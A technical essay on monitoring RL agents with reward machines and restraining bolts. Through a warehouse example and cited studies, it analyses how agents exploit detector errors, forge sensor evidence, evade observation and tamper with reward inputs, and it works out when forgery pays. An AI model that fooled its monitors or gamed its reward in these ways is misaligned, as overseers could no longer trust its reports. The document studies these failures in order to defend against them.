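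"Ship requested" describes an action that the monitor mediates. If every route passes through the monitor, the request is hard to misreport, because the monitor has to receive it before anything can happen. "Inspected" describes the world, so the monitor needs evidence for it from another source. The warehouse propositions divide as follows.

| Proposition | What it describes | What the monitor relies on |
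|---|---|---|
| Ship requested | Mediated action | Its own record of the request |
| Not yet shipped | Consequence of mediation | Its record that it has kept the door locked, if there is no other way out |
| Shipped | The world | The dock scanner, since the door can open without the parcel leaving |
| Inspection requested | Mediated action | Its own record of the request |
| Inspected | The world | The camera over the bench |
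| Arrived | The world | A sensor in the loading bay |
| Same barcode in both requests | Mediated action | The numbers in its own records |
| Same parcel at the bench and the dock | The world | Scans of the parcel at both places |
| Finish requested | Mediated action | Its own record of the request |

A successful inspection request shows only that the agent asked for an inspection and the station returned a success message. That isn't enough to establish "inspected", so the monitor still depends on how the station decides what to return. Barke and Murali (2026), in *Agents as Software*, make a similar point about refunds. A refund request can have a valid order number and amount and still be unjustified because the shop has not received the returned item. In their example, the order system reports that the customer has not sent the item back, so the monitor blocks the refund and the agent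 asks for confirmation of the return.

The agent's own statement that the item has arrived would not count as evidence. Ferrando's monitors likewise ignore approvals that an agent merely claims in a report request. Barke and Murali add that evidence can expire. A calendar slot that was free at the start of a conversation may be taken by the time the agent tries to book it, and an inspection report may no longer apply if someone has since repacked the parcel.

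A shield with complete mediation can therefore guarantee that no parcel leaves the warehouse before the camera has reported an inspection, but it cannot guarantee that the report is true.

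## How detector errors break the link between rule and event

The camera over the inspection bench can be wrong even when no agent is trying to fool it. Dust on the lens may make it miss an inspection, or a passing forklift may make it report one that never happened. The monitor then applies its rule correctly to an inaccurate report. Because a reward machine has a memory, one such mistake can affect the rest of the episode.

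### How one false label persists

A reward without memory recovers from a sensor error at the next correct reading, but a reward machine may not. Suppose the camera wrongly reports "inspected" at the first step and is right from then on. The machine moves to "inspected", and later readings of "nothing" keep it there, because no transition leads back to "not inspected". If the agent ships the uninspected parcel fifty steps later, the machine still gives a reward of 1.

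| Error | Effect on the warehouse machine | Whether later correct labels can repair it |
|---|---|---|
| False "inspected" | Rewards an uninspected shipment | No |
| Missed "inspected" | Fails a correct shipment | Yes, if the agent repeats the inspection before shipping |
| False "shipped" before an inspection | Moves to "failed" | No |
| False "shipped" after an inspection | Gives the reward while the parcel is still in the warehouse | No |
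| Missed "shipped" | Can overlook an uninspected shipment | Only if the scanner reads the parcel again |

Monitors for ordinary software have the same problem when a network loses messages. *Optimal Runtime Verification of Finite State Properties over Lossy Event Streams* (2020) points out that a monitor that treats an incomplete stream of events as complete may miss a violation or report one that never happened. Its remedy is to model the possible losses in advance and design the monitor to account for them, although this generally makes the verdicts less precise.

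Small error rates also add up over many steps. If the camera has an independent 1% chance of falsely reporting an inspection at each step, the chance of at least one false report in 100 steps is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

Reports of rare events are especially unreliable. Parac and colleagues give the example of a grid with coffee in 2 of its 108 squares. The sensor detects coffee 99% of the time when it is there, and correctly reports its absence 99% of the time when it isn't. If the agent is equally likely to be in any square, the probability that a report of coffee is true is

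(0.99 × 2/108) / (0.99 × 2/108 + 0.01 × 106/108) ≈ 0.65

The 106 squares without coffee produce about one false report for every two true ones. Inspections are also rare compared with steps in which nothing happens, so about a third of the inspections reported by an equally accurate camera could be false.

### Trained agents with corrupted labels

*Adversarial Attacks to Reward Machine-based Reinforcement Learning* (Nodari, 2023) measured how badly such errors affect trained agents. The study predates the main methods for learning reward machines from noisy labels. It used three gridworlds with the same map, in which a hallway connects three rooms and the agent can see only the room it is in.

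- In Cookie World, the agent presses a button in one room, which makes a cookie appear in one of the other two. It then has to find the cookie and eat it.
- In Keys World, the agent has to open two doors to reach a goal. The two keys are in the side rooms, and it can carry only one at a time.
- In Symbol World, a sign gives one of nine instructions about which symbol to collect and where. Collecting the wrong one ends the episode with a reward of −1.

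Each agent had a correct handwritten reward machine and used the machine's state to remember things like whether it had pressed the button. For each world, Nodari trained ten agents with ordinary rewards and ten with reward shaping. Nine of the ten Keys World agents trained with ordinary rewards never learned a reliable policy, so Nodari discarded them, leaving a single agent for those results. Without label errors, the remaining agents completed their tasks in all 1,000 test episodes of up to 500 steps each.

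Nodari then altered labels on their way to the agent. *Assessing the Robustness of Intelligence-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (Nodari and Cerutti, 2023) describes this test in Cookie World and Symbol World. With a set probability, a program replaced one event in the label with a random one, or removed it if the draw produced the same event. The paper's success rates match the failure rates in Nodari's thesis, so the two works are not independent evidence. In a separate test, Nodari only removed events. The table shows how often the ordinary agents failed.

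| World | 10% of labels falsified | 50% falsified | Events removed from 10% of labels | Removed from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cookie World | 15.8% | 54.8% | 1.5% | 11.7% |
| Keys World (one agent) | 18.5% | 80.9% | 10.3% | 59.1% |
| Symbol World | 0.7% | 7.1% | 0% | 0% |

The ten Keys World agents trained with shaping failed 17.5% of the time when 10% of labels were falsified, and 10.3% of the time when events were removed from 10% of labels. The results for random errors in that world therefore don't depend on one unusual agent.

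In a more selective attack, the attacker could observe the machine state and removed only the labels that would trigger one chosen transition, stopping after the first unbroken run of them. The single ordinary Keys World agent failed in 66.4% of episodes, although the attacker altered only 0.19% of labels, or roughly one per failed episode of 500 steps. The ten agents trained with shaping failed in only 4.3% of episodes under the same attack. Nodari suggests that shaping made them more robust. That may be true, but one ordinary agent is too few for a comparison. The result shows that losing one or two labels can defeat a trained agent, but not how often other agents would fail this way.

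### Why the three worlds differ

The only important information for the Symbol World machine is the instruction on the sign. Missing it once does little harm because the sign is still there at the next step. After reading it, the machine moves to one of nine states, one for each instruction, and few later errors matter. But a false label at the moment of reading can send the machine to the state for a different instruction. Nodari and Cerutti point out that the agent then pursues the wrong goal even if every later label is correct. Symbol World agents that failed because of random false labels always collected a wrong symbol, and they took about as many steps as successful agents.

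In Cookie World, the machine also responds to the absence of events. After the button press, if a label places the agent in one side room and doesn't mention a cookie, the machine records that the cookie is in the other. A false label that places the agent in a side room while it is still in the hallway can therefore make the machine record the wrong location. Every Cookie World failure under random false labels was a timeout, which fits an agent that keeps searching in the wrong place. Removing the first report of a button press caused no failures, because the agent could press the button again. Removing every such report made the ordinary agents fail every time, but the attacker had to alter 73% of labels.

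The Keys World machine must track two keys. If a report omits one of two keys in the same room, the machine records one key in each side room. The agent also can't pick up the same key twice, whereas it can press the button in Cookie World any number of times. These differences may explain why a brief loss of labels did so much more damage in Keys World than in Cookie World.

Nodari corrupted the labels from outside after training, when the reward no longer affected the agents. The experiments therefore measure how much worse agents perform when their memory is wrong. The same could happen to an agent that relies on the machine state sent by a restraining bolt. The experiments do not measure how often false labels would give an agent reward it had not earned, or what the agent would learn from that reward during training.

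### Tracking a belief instead of a state

One way to handle unreliable labels is to stop treating the machine state as certain. Prob-IRM, a method that Parać and colleagues introduced in 2024, gives each machine state a probability. The October 2026 version by Parac and colleagues adopts a way of updating these probabilities that Andrew Li and co-authors had studied earlier. If b(u) is the current probability of state u, and P(L) is the probability that L is the correct set of events, the new probability of state u′ is

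b′(u′) = Σ P(L) × b(u), summed over every pair of u and L for which δᵤ(u, L) = u′

Suppose the warehouse machine is certainly in "not inspected", and the camera reports an inspection that has a 0.65 probability of being real. The belief becomes 0.35 for "not inspected" and 0.65 for "inspected". If the parcel then definitely ships, the belief becomes 0.35 for "failed" and 0.65 for "done". Prob-IRM gives 1 for success and −1 for failure, so the agent receives the expected value, 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30, and would receive more if the report were more reliable.

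Prob-IRM also learns the machine. It samples ten definite traces from each uncertain one, then searches for a simple machine that explains as many of them as possible, giving more likely traces more weight. This requires knowing for certain how each episode ended, which Parac and colleagues suggest a human supervisor could judge. In the warehouse, someone would have to know whether the parcel had been inspected before it shipped. A designer with that information could base the reward on it directly, but the belief calculation could still be useful to someone who lacks it and already has a rule.

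Parac and colleagues tested sensor confidences of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8, where confidence is the probability that a reported event really happened. These levels are milder than they sound, because a confidence of 0.8 would require a sensor that is right in about 99.5% of steps if events were as rare as in the coffee example. A confidence of 0.8 is therefore not comparable with falsifying 20% of labels in Nodari's experiments. In the main tests, errors also affected only the first event the task required, or the first two if their order did not matter.

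Three tasks took place in an office grid and three in a continuous space, where the agent had to touch moving balls in a certain colour order. Prob-IRM generally performed about as well as agents given a correct handwritten reward machine, though it often took longer to train. It did worse when it had to visit four places in order at a confidence of 0.8, which the researchers attribute to one difficult run. An older program that learns reward machines without allowing for noise did well on five of the six tasks with perfect labels, but got worse with noisy ones. A neural network with its own memory and no reward machine never reliably completed the office tasks. It learned two of the ball tasks more slowly than Prob-IRM and made no progress on the third.

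At a confidence of 0.8, Prob-IRM did well on sequences of up to three places, less well at four and much worse at five. If each report independently has a 0.8 probability of being real, three reports are all real 51% of the time, and five only 33% of the time. Longer sequences therefore give the program fewer error-free examples from which to learn the correct order.

When all three sensors in the coffee task were noisy, the learned machine outperformed the handwritten one. Each step carried a small probability that the task was already complete. In the handwritten machine, these probabilities built up until episodes ended too early, while in the learned machine they built up more slowly. A rule that is correct for perfect detectors may therefore not be best for faulty ones. Replacing the simulated sensors with trained classifiers kept both machines from reaching top performance.

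The belief calculation also treats repeated readings as independent evidence. In one example, the agent stays in the same square and gets the same reading three times. Its belief that it has found coffee rises from 0.65 to 0.88 and then 0.96, although the later readings add no information. Parac and colleagues saw little effect from this in their experiments.

A learned machine can also leave out a requirement that the environment happens to enforce. Parac and colleagues give the example of an office that the agent can reach only by passing the coffee machine. Prob-IRM would learn a machine that rewards reaching the office without requiring coffee. Similarly, if the dock door opened only for inspected parcels, Prob-IRM might learn a machine that rewards shipping alone. If the lock later broke, that machine would reward uninspected shipments.

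### A restraining bolt with uncertain sensors

In 2021, Verma and colleagues tried a simpler approach for restraining bolts. A classifier gives each proposition a score between 0 and 1, and the bolt treats the proposition as true if the score is at least 0.5. If a transition relies on a score between 0.5 and 0.9, the machine still makes the transition, but the agent receives a penalty. The designer usually makes the penalty smaller than the reward for satisfying the rule, so that the agent still gains by complying.

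Verma and colleagues trained agents on images of a 6-by-6 grid and checked by hand that the agents followed all four rules. In Breakout, their agent did not learn to clear the left column of bricks, even after 2.8 million frames.

One of the grid rules required the agent to visit either the top-right or the bottom-left corner. The classifier for the bottom-left corner never scored above 0.87, so going there always brought a penalty. The agent went to the top-right corner, where the classifier worked perfectly. Verma and colleagues wanted this result because it made the agent's compliance easier for the bolt to observe. But the penalty depends on the classifier's score, whether or not the event happened. A real inspection in poor light might score 0.7 and bring a penalty, while a convincing photograph might score 0.95 and bring none.

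### Random errors and errors the agent selects

Two detectors with the same average error rate can give an agent very different incentives. Suppose the warehouse camera falsely reports "inspected" in 1% of steps, at random. An agent that can read the machine state could take the parcel straight to the dock, wait for a false report and then ship. At γ = 0.9, the expected return would be about 0.08, compared with 0.31 for taking the parcel to the distant bench to be inspected. Waiting would be the better policy only if the error rate were above about 5%.

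Now suppose the camera makes a false report whenever the agent stops in one particular spot, and never otherwise. If there are 100 spots and the agent visits them equally often, the average error rate is again 1%. But an agent that learned to stop there on its way to the dock would get a return of 0.73, the same as with the photograph. Training would then make the error more common, because the agent would return to the spot in every episode.

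Repeated readings help only with the random errors. Requiring two reports in a row would reduce the chance of a false inspection from 1% to 0.01% for any given pair of steps, if the errors were independent. In the bad spot, the camera would make the same mistake twice, and a belief calculation that assumed independence would assign the false inspection a higher probability each time. A designer can estimate the average rate of random errors from ordinary behaviour and allow for it, but if the agent can select the errors, the designer needs to know the highest error rate in any situation the agent can bring about.

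## When the learner can influence what the monitor sees

An agent that can move things around the warehouse can cause the camera to make a mistake, for example by holding up a photograph, instead of looking for a spot where the camera already makes mistakes. Keeping the monitor's rules, memory and reward channel out of reach does not prevent this, because the agent affects the camera the same way an honest agent does, by changing what is in front of it.

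### A false report as an ordinary policy

The central argument has four steps:

1. The monitor calculates the reward from its rules, its stored machine state and the reported labels.
2. The labels depend on the state of the environment, which includes whatever is in front of the sensors.
3. The agent's actions change the state of the environment.
4. If some sequence of actions produces a label without the event, the product process contains a policy that follows this sequence, and that policy earns whatever reward the label brings.

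None of these steps involves write access to the monitor. When the agent reaches a state with a photograph in front of the camera, the labelling function returns {inspected} and the machine moves to "inspected". The learning algorithm treats this as progress, because nothing in the product process records whether an inspector was there.

Every policy therefore has two returns. Its reported return is the expected discounted reward that the monitor issues. Its true return is what the same monitor would issue with perfect detectors. Training raises the reported return, but the designer wants a high true return.

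An agent that can read the rules may learn the value of a false report before it benefits from one. Suppose it happens to carry the photograph past the camera after a real inspection, and the camera reports "inspected" again. The machine stays in the same state, but the counterfactual update for "not inspected" records that the same action would have moved the machine forward.

### The honest route and the photograph

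Suppose the discount factor is 0.95 and the dock is three steps from the shelf. An honest agent gets the parcel inspected at step 7 and ships it at step 10. An agent with a photograph gets the false report at step 2 and ships at step 5.

| Route | "Inspected" reported | "Shipped" reported | Reported return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the bench, then ship | Step 7 | Step 10 | 0.95⁹ ≈ 0.630 | 0.630 |
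| Show the photograph, then ship | Step 2 | Step 5 | 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.815 | 0 |
| Ship straight away | Never | Step 3 | 0 | 0 |

The forged trace is { }, {inspected}, { }, { }, {shipped}. It satisfies the warehouse formula and takes the machine to "done" through the same two transitions as the honest trace. An auditor who examined the rules, the stored state and the reward log would find no errors, even though the policy with the highest reported return has a true return of 0.

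Changing the size of the reward would not help, since a reward of 10 would return 6.30 for the honest route and 8.15 for the photograph. A penalty for reaching "failed" would not help either, because the forged trace never reaches it. The designer could reject any inspection reported before step 7, but the agent could then wait and hold up the photograph at step 7. Both routes would return 0.630, so the agent would have no reason to prefer the bench.

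Honesty is optimal when the best honest policy has a reported return at least as high as that of every policy that relies on a false report. For a single reward of 1, suppose the honest route succeeds with probability p and pays at step m, while the forgery succeeds with probability q, pays at step n and earns nothing if it fails. Honesty is then optimal if

q ≤ p × γ^(m − n)

In the warehouse, with p = 1, the right-hand side is 0.95⁵, or about 0.774, so the photograph is the better choice if it fools the camera more than 77% of the time. A more patient agent needs a more reliable forgery, and at γ = 0.99 the threshold is about 95%. But even an agent with γ = 1 would do better with a photograph that works 95% of the time if the bench is out of order one day in ten.

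The threshold is much lower if the agent can check whether the forgery worked. A restraining bolt sends the agent the machine state, so an agent whose photograph has failed can see "not inspected" and go to the bench after all. The failed attempt costs it two steps, so it ships at step 12 for a return of 0.95¹¹, or about 0.569. Trying the photograph first is then worthwhile if

q × 0.815 + (1 − q) × 0.569 > 0.630

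which holds when q is above about 25%. The agent needs the machine state to learn the task, but the same information makes it cheap to experiment with the camera.

### What the restraining-bolt theorem covers

The theorem on restraining bolts applies to this warehouse too. De Giacomo and colleagues assume that the agent's actions lead to some probability distribution over its next features and the bolt's next readings. They call this assumption "quite loose", because the designer can add as many readings as necessary to make it true. Holding up a photograph is consistent with the assumption, since the reading {inspected} follows with some probability.

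If the theorem's conditions hold, the optimal policy the warehouse agent can learn is to use the photograph. The proof uses the readings only to advance the automaton, so it would still work if "inspected" were called "camera pattern 17". De Giacomo and colleagues define a feature as any function from states of the world to values, so a camera reading counts as a feature whether or not its name is accurate.

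De Giacomo and colleagues trained their agents in simulation, with virtual sensors in place of real ones, so their experiments did not raise this problem. For a real cocktail party, they suggest that the bolt could use a commercial face-recognition service to identify guests and their ages. If that service mistook a teenager for an adult whenever the robot approached from one side, a robot still learning at the party could serve the teenager alcohol from that side, and the bolt would record no violation.

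An agent can obtain a misleading trace by creating a false signal, by avoiding observation, or by going where the detector is already wrong.

### Creating a false signal

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* reported in 2017 that a robot claw misled human evaluators by only appearing to hold an object. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) adds that the human supervisors mistakenly gave this behaviour a high reward. The camera worked correctly, and its image showed the claw overlapping the object. The supervisors made the error because they judged the grasp from a flat image, which contains little information about depth.

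The agent probably didn't need a plan to discover this. Ordinary movements would sometimes have put the claw in front of the object, the evaluators would have approved, and training would have made them more common. The argument that an agent is unlikely to stumble on its reward button is weaker for input tampering, because even an untrained policy moves its claw in every episode.

In their 2021 paper, Everitt and colleagues built a gridworld in which the agent can falsify what its reward function sees. The agent and its reward function share a view of four tiles, and the reward depends on how many diamonds appear in the latest view of the goal area. Each visit to a special tile adds a fake diamond to the view, and the fakes move with the agent. The agent gets the highest reward by filling all four tiles of the view with fakes and walking to the goal area, without moving any real diamonds.

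They describe the observation as O(Sₜ; Θₜ), where Sₜ is the state of the world and Θₜ describes how the relevant features of that state appear to the sensor. The agent tampers with the input by pushing Θₜ outside the range the designer intended. In the causal diagram, the path runs from action A₁ to Θ₂, then to the observation O₂ and the reward R₂, so the agent can tamper without changing the reward function. As with editing, whether tampering earns the agent more reward depends on numbers like those in the warehouse table.

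When the agent and the reward function share the same observations, the agent has some reason not to tamper. Fake diamonds placed in front of the camera also block the agent's own view, and it may need accurate observations to choose its next actions. Everitt and colleagues point out that this deterrent disappears when the agent and the reward function have different observations, which strengthens the overall incentive to tamper. A restraining bolt has its own sensors, so the warehouse agent can cover the bolt's camera and still find its way to the dock.

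### Avoiding observation

When a monitor receives no label for an event, it usually treats the event as not having happened. Suppose the warehouse agent has its own reward for delivering parcels, and the monitor only penalizes uninspected shipments. If the agent carries parcels out through a fire exit that has no scanner, the trace stays empty and the monitor applies no penalty.

Andrew Li, Chen and colleagues (2022), whose belief calculation Prob-IRM uses, describe a similar case in *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL*. A vehicle has to drive through an intersection with a traffic light to collect a package and then return home. It must not cross on red, but its only camera faces forwards, so it can't see the light when it crosses in reverse. Suppose its detector reports a violation only when the probability of one is at least 0.5. If the light is red less than half the time, reversing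 never produces a reported violation. The vehicle can then save time by reversing through the intersection instead of waiting for green.

In 2022 this was a hypothetical example, although the researchers also trained agents in the same environment and found that the method with the 0.5 threshold failed to learn the task. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) later reported that agents using this method often reversed through the intersection, even when the light was red. Agents that kept a probability for each machine state instead of rounding learned to face the light and wait.

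### Choosing where the detector errs

Keeping probabilities created a different problem in the same group's mining example. A robot gets a reward for digging up gold and taking it to a depot, but it can't reliably tell gold from iron pyrite, a worthless mineral that looks similar. Every dig in a cell gives the same mineral, but the belief calculation again treats repeated readings as new evidence. If the robot starts with a belief of 0.3 that a cell contains gold, the probability that it has obtained some should stay at 0.3 however many times it digs there. The calculation instead gives 1 − 0.7ᵏ after k digs, which is 0.51 after two digs and about 0.83 after five.

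In both the 2022 and 2024 experiments, agents that used this calculation dug repeatedly in the same places. They received a small penalty for each movement but none for digging, so they also avoided penalties by digging again instead of trying another cell. The 2024 agents with a 0.5 threshold made a different mistake. Their detector gave one pyrite cell a 0.6 probability of containing gold, and they typically dug there once and went straight to the depot.

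The kitchen example has a similar error. A cleaning robot must make sure three chores are done before it leaves the house. Each chore has a 1/3 probability of being done already, but the robot can't check until it enters the kitchen. The belief calculation treats every step outside the kitchen as another 1/3 chance, so after t steps it gives each chore a probability of 1 − (2/3)ᵗ of being done.

| Steps outside the kitchen | Calculated probability for each chore | Correct probability |
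|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.87 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.33 |

This too began as a hypothetical example in 2022, when the experiments showed only that agents using the calculation failed to learn the task. In 2024, Li and colleagues observed such agents wandering outside the kitchen and leaving the chores undone.

In all these experiments, the training reward came from the true labels. The faulty detectors affected only the agents' estimates of the machine state, so no agent was rewarded for a false report. In the mining task, each agent estimated the value of an action by averaging over machine states, weighted by its belief. Digging again could therefore raise its estimate of the value of a trip to the depot without making the trip any more successful. The results are evidence that agents can learn to act on errors in their own evidence even when the reward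 is correct, but they are not examples of agents gaining reward by tampering with a monitor's input.

Li and colleagues also prove that the choice of detector does not affect optimal behaviour in their setting, because the reward depends on what really happened. An outside monitor that rewards reported labels lacks this protection. Suppose a monitor issued the expected reward under its belief, as Prob-IRM does in the work of Parac and colleagues, and computed that belief with the faulty kitchen calculation. If the robot left after ten steps outside, the monitor would calculate a probability of about 0.95 that all three chores were done, when the correct probability would be 1/27, or about 0.04.

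More recently, *CriticHack* (2026) tested what happens when the detector does supply the reward, using reward models that score a robot's performance from camera images and an instruction. The researchers trained a robot policy to open a particular drawer, using scores from a reward model called Robometer. The success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the rate at which the robot opened a different drawer rose by 10.9 points. When the simulator's own record of task completion supplied the reward instead, only the success rate rose. A second reward model had the same problem, and the effect also appeared on a physical robot.

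Training can make a wrong action more common even if the reward model gives real successes the highest scores. Suppose it gives 0.1 for making no progress, 0.6 for opening the wrong drawer and 0.9 for opening the right one, and the untrained policy does these 60%, 20% and 20% of the time. Opening either drawer scores above the average of 0.36, so training initially makes both actions more common. Honest behaviour is optimal here, but if training stops early, the policy could still open the wrong drawer more often than it did at the start.

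### Delusion boxes

Theorists studied input tampering well before these experiments. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau imagined a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent replace the observations it receives from the world with any others it chooses, and asked which kinds of ideal agent would use it. This part of their analysis separates input tampering from specification editing because the agents cannot change their own goals.

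A reinforcement-learning agent with a box that lets it set its own reward will use it to get the maximum reward at every step. If the agent is unsure whether it has such a box, it will try to use one once the probability that it has one exceeds 1/(2 − r), where r is the average reward it expects without the box and the maximum reward is 1. If r is 0.5, the agent needs to be about 67% sure.

Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent is closer to an agent with a reward machine. It has a fixed goal defined over the sequence of observations, much as a reward machine defines success over a trace, and it can achieve the goal only once. The value of success halves with each step of delay. The agent uses the box if the probability that it has one exceeds 2^(n − m), where n is the length of the shortest sequence of false observations that satisfies the goal and m is the number of steps needed to achieve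 the goal without the box.

Repeating the photograph comparison with a discount factor of 0.5 instead of 0.95 gives a threshold of 1/32, or about 3%, for the warehouse's 5 and 10 steps. An agent that discounts heavily will try even an unlikely forgery if it saves enough time.

An agent that seeks correct predictions would also use the box, because it could feed itself a predictable sequence. The exception was an agent that seeks knowledge about its environment, which would not keep using the box because false observations it wrote itself would teach it nothing about its real environment. But a designer who wants parcels inspected and shipped can't simply switch to an agent that only seeks knowledge.

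Ring and Orseau offer informal arguments about idealized agents, which no computer could fully implement. Their box also gives the agent complete control over its observations, whereas a photograph affects one camera. But the warehouse agent is better placed to cheat in one respect, because it keeps its own sensors and deceives only the monitor's, while the goal-seeking agent has to blind itself to the world when it uses the box.

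### Why reward alone cannot expose false reports

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) shows that even an agent trying to maximize its true return generally can't work out which reports are false from the rewards alone. The paper defines a corrupt-reward decision process, which adds a corruption function C to an ordinary decision process. If the true reward in state s is R(s), the agent observes C(s, R(s)). The function can leave the reward unchanged in some states and replace it with anything in others.

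Describing a reward machine this way requires a state that includes both the machine state the monitor has stored and the one the true events would have produced. After the photograph, the stored state is "inspected" and the true one is "not inspected". When the parcel ships, the dock scanner reports it correctly, but the reward is still corrupt because of the earlier false report. Checking the sensors when the reward is given would therefore miss the problem.

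Everitt and colleagues measure performance by regret, which is how much less true reward a policy gets than the best policy for that environment. Their first theorem is an impossibility result. If every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, then every policy's worst-case regret is at least half the highest worst-case regret of any policy.

The proof pairs each environment with a mirror environment. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and if a state's true reward is R(s) in the original, it is 1 − R(s) in the mirror. The mirror's corruption function makes the observed rewards the same as in the original. For example, in one warehouse, shipping after a real inspection might have a true reward of 1 and shipping after the photograph a true reward of 0. In the mirror warehouse these true rewards are swapped, but the agent observes a reward of 1 in all four cases. Since the agent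 observes the same things in both environments, it behaves the same way in both. Its true rewards in the two add up to 1 at every step, so a policy that does well in one does badly in the other.

This theorem allows for absurd possibilities, such as a designer who wants photographs instead of inspections, and Everitt and colleagues don't find the result surprising. They therefore make the problem easier by assuming that only a few states can be corrupt, that the agent can reach every state and stay there, and that many states have high true rewards. Even so, they construct sets of environments in which an ordinary reward-maximizing agent has a long-run average regret of 1 − 1/n per step in the worst case, where n is the number of states that might be corrupt. With 100 such states, this is 0.99 out of a possible 1.

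An agent that treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true reward can do just as badly. After exploring, it will usually settle on the state that looks best given its prior beliefs. But in another environment in the set, the observations are the same and that state has the lowest true reward. The agent can never tell which environment it is in.

These are worst cases, so they don't predict how often a real agent would fail. The difficulty arises because an agent in ordinary reinforcement learning learns about a state's reward only by being in that state. If the reward observed there is too high, no other observation reveals the error. The designer can avoid the impossibility result only by adding assumptions or evidence, such as a set of states whose rewards are known to be correct.

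### When separation does protect the intention

The argument so far depends on the agent being able to produce a label without the event, which it often can't do. In Breakout, for example, the bolt's virtual sensors read which bricks remain from the simulator. The agent has no action that makes an intact brick look broken, so it has to break the brick to get the label.

The exact condition concerns every transition that the agent could bring about. Let L be the labelling function that the monitor uses and E the function that gives the events that really happened. Separation preserves the intended reward if

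L(s, a, s′) = E(s, a, s′)

for every transition (s, a, s′) that the agent can reach under any policy available to it. The agent must also have no way to edit the monitor.

This is enough because a second copy of the machine that read the true events would start in the same state and receive the same set of propositions at every step, so it would always move to the same next state and give the same reward. Every policy's reported return therefore equals its true return, and the same policies are optimal under both. This holds for any discount factor and any learning algorithm, however capable the agent becomes at choosing among policies. The rule can still be wrong, so specification gaming remains possible.

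The condition is slightly stricter than necessary, because some errors never affect the reward. For example, a second, false report of an inspection makes no difference if the machine is already in the "inspected" state. The condition only needs to prevent the agent from causing false reports of events that help earn a reward and from hiding events that bring a penalty.

Real detectors rarely satisfy the condition perfectly, but if the reported and true returns differ by at most ε for every available policy, then a policy with the highest reported return has a true return within 2ε of the best possible. One ε allows for overestimating the chosen policy and the other for underestimating the best one. This bound doesn't help in the warehouse, where the photograph's reported return exceeds its true return by 0.815.

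In 2017, Everitt and colleagues considered a similar assumption, that the observed reward never differs from the true reward by more than a small amount. They rejected it because all their examples of corruption violated it. Those examples included states with high observed reward and little or no true reward.

The *CriticHack* comparison fits the condition well. When the reward came from the simulator's record of task completion, opening the wrong drawer did not count as success, and training did not make it more common. The robot and task were the same in both cases, so the difference came from the source of the reward. The condition is also realistic for actions that must pass through the monitor, such as shipping requests.

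A camera's perfect record on honest deliveries does not show that it satisfies the condition, because those deliveries never include a photograph. The reachable transitions also depend on what the agent can do. A camera may satisfy the condition when the robot can only push parcels, but fail it once the designer gives the robot an arm.

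## Making the monitor's evidence harder to influence

A designer who can't stop the warehouse agent from holding up a photograph can still reduce the reward the agent gets from it. The monitor could compare the camera's images with its other records, or someone could open a sample of parcels at the dock. Every such remedy needs a source of information that is harder for the agent to corrupt than the camera.

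### Estimating the machine state from the whole history

Li and colleagues' 2024 work on the mining robot and the kitchen compared three ways to estimate the machine state from an unreliable detector. The naive method rounds each detector output to true or false. Independent belief updating uses the same calculation as Prob-IRM. Temporal dependency modelling uses a model, usually a neural network, to predict the probability of each machine state directly from the whole history of observations and actions, without running the machine on labels.

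A method is consistent if, given the best possible detector, it produces the correct probabilities for every history. All three methods are consistent when the observations reveal the full state of the environment, because a perfect detector is then possible. When part of the state is hidden, only direct prediction is guaranteed to be consistent.

A warehouse version of their counterexample shows why. Suppose something blocks the camera's view of the bench for one step, and an inspection happens in half of such cases. The correct probability of "inspected" is then 0.5, which the naive method can't represent. At the next step, a clear view of the parcel shows that it has no inspection seal, so the correct probability drops to 0. Under independent updating, the estimate stays at 0.5 or higher whatever the detector outputs, because no transition leads from "inspected" back to "not inspected".

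Treating each observation as independent evidence also fails when errors are correlated, as in the mining task. A direct predictor trained on whole histories can learn that a second dig in the same cell adds no information.

Li and colleagues trained their detectors and predictors on 2,000 episodes of random behaviour from each of three environments, labelled with the true events and machine states. The environments were the traffic light, the kitchen and a simulation in which a robot car had to touch a pillar of a named colour. Over eight runs, agents with direct prediction did about as well as agents given the true labels, while agents with a general-purpose memory and no reward machine made little progress. On 100 test episodes, the direct predictor also gave the true machine state a higher probability than the other methods.

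In the colour task, the two weaker methods also led to good policies, although their estimates on random episodes were poor. The detectors were least certain when the car was at the edge of a pillar's range, and the agent could reduce that uncertainty by driving closer. It benefited from accurate evidence because its reward came from the true events. The warehouse agent gains when the evidence is inaccurate, so it would use its influence over the evidence to make the estimate worse.

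A monitor that based its rewards on a direct predictor would therefore have to handle photographs, which might never appear in 2,000 episodes of random behaviour. In the traffic light and kitchen tasks, Li and colleagues kept training the predictor on the agent's own episodes. Doing the same in the warehouse would eventually expose the predictor to the photograph, but someone would have to label those episodes correctly, and a designer who could do that for every delivery wouldn't need the camera. The designer would also have to retrain the predictor whenever the rule changed, because each predictor is specific to one reward machine.

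### Rewarding a belief about the world

After holding up its photograph, an agent that plans with a model of the world may still predict that the parcel will have no seal when someone opens the lorry. Bill Hibbard proposed in 2012 that designers calculate the reward from the agent's belief about the hidden state instead of from its observations. Everitt and colleagues analyse this proposal in their 2021 paper on reward tampering.

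The agent's predictive model condenses past observations and actions into a belief state Bₜ and uses it to predict future observations. The reward is R(Bₜ; Θ) instead of R(Oₜ; Θ). In the gridworld with fake diamonds, trying to add a fifth fake removes them all and clears the agent's view. Keeping track of the real diamonds helps the model predict what the agent would see afterwards, and a reward based on that part of the belief state would count only real ones.

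This works only if observations sometimes reveal whether the agent has done the task. If nothing in the agent's future depends on the seal, nothing trains its model to record whether an inspection took place. The reward function must also interpret the belief state correctly. The vector (0.9, 0.1) might mean a 90% chance of "inspected" in one version of the model and a 10% chance after retraining. In a large neural network, nobody assigns these meanings, so the designer would have to discover them.

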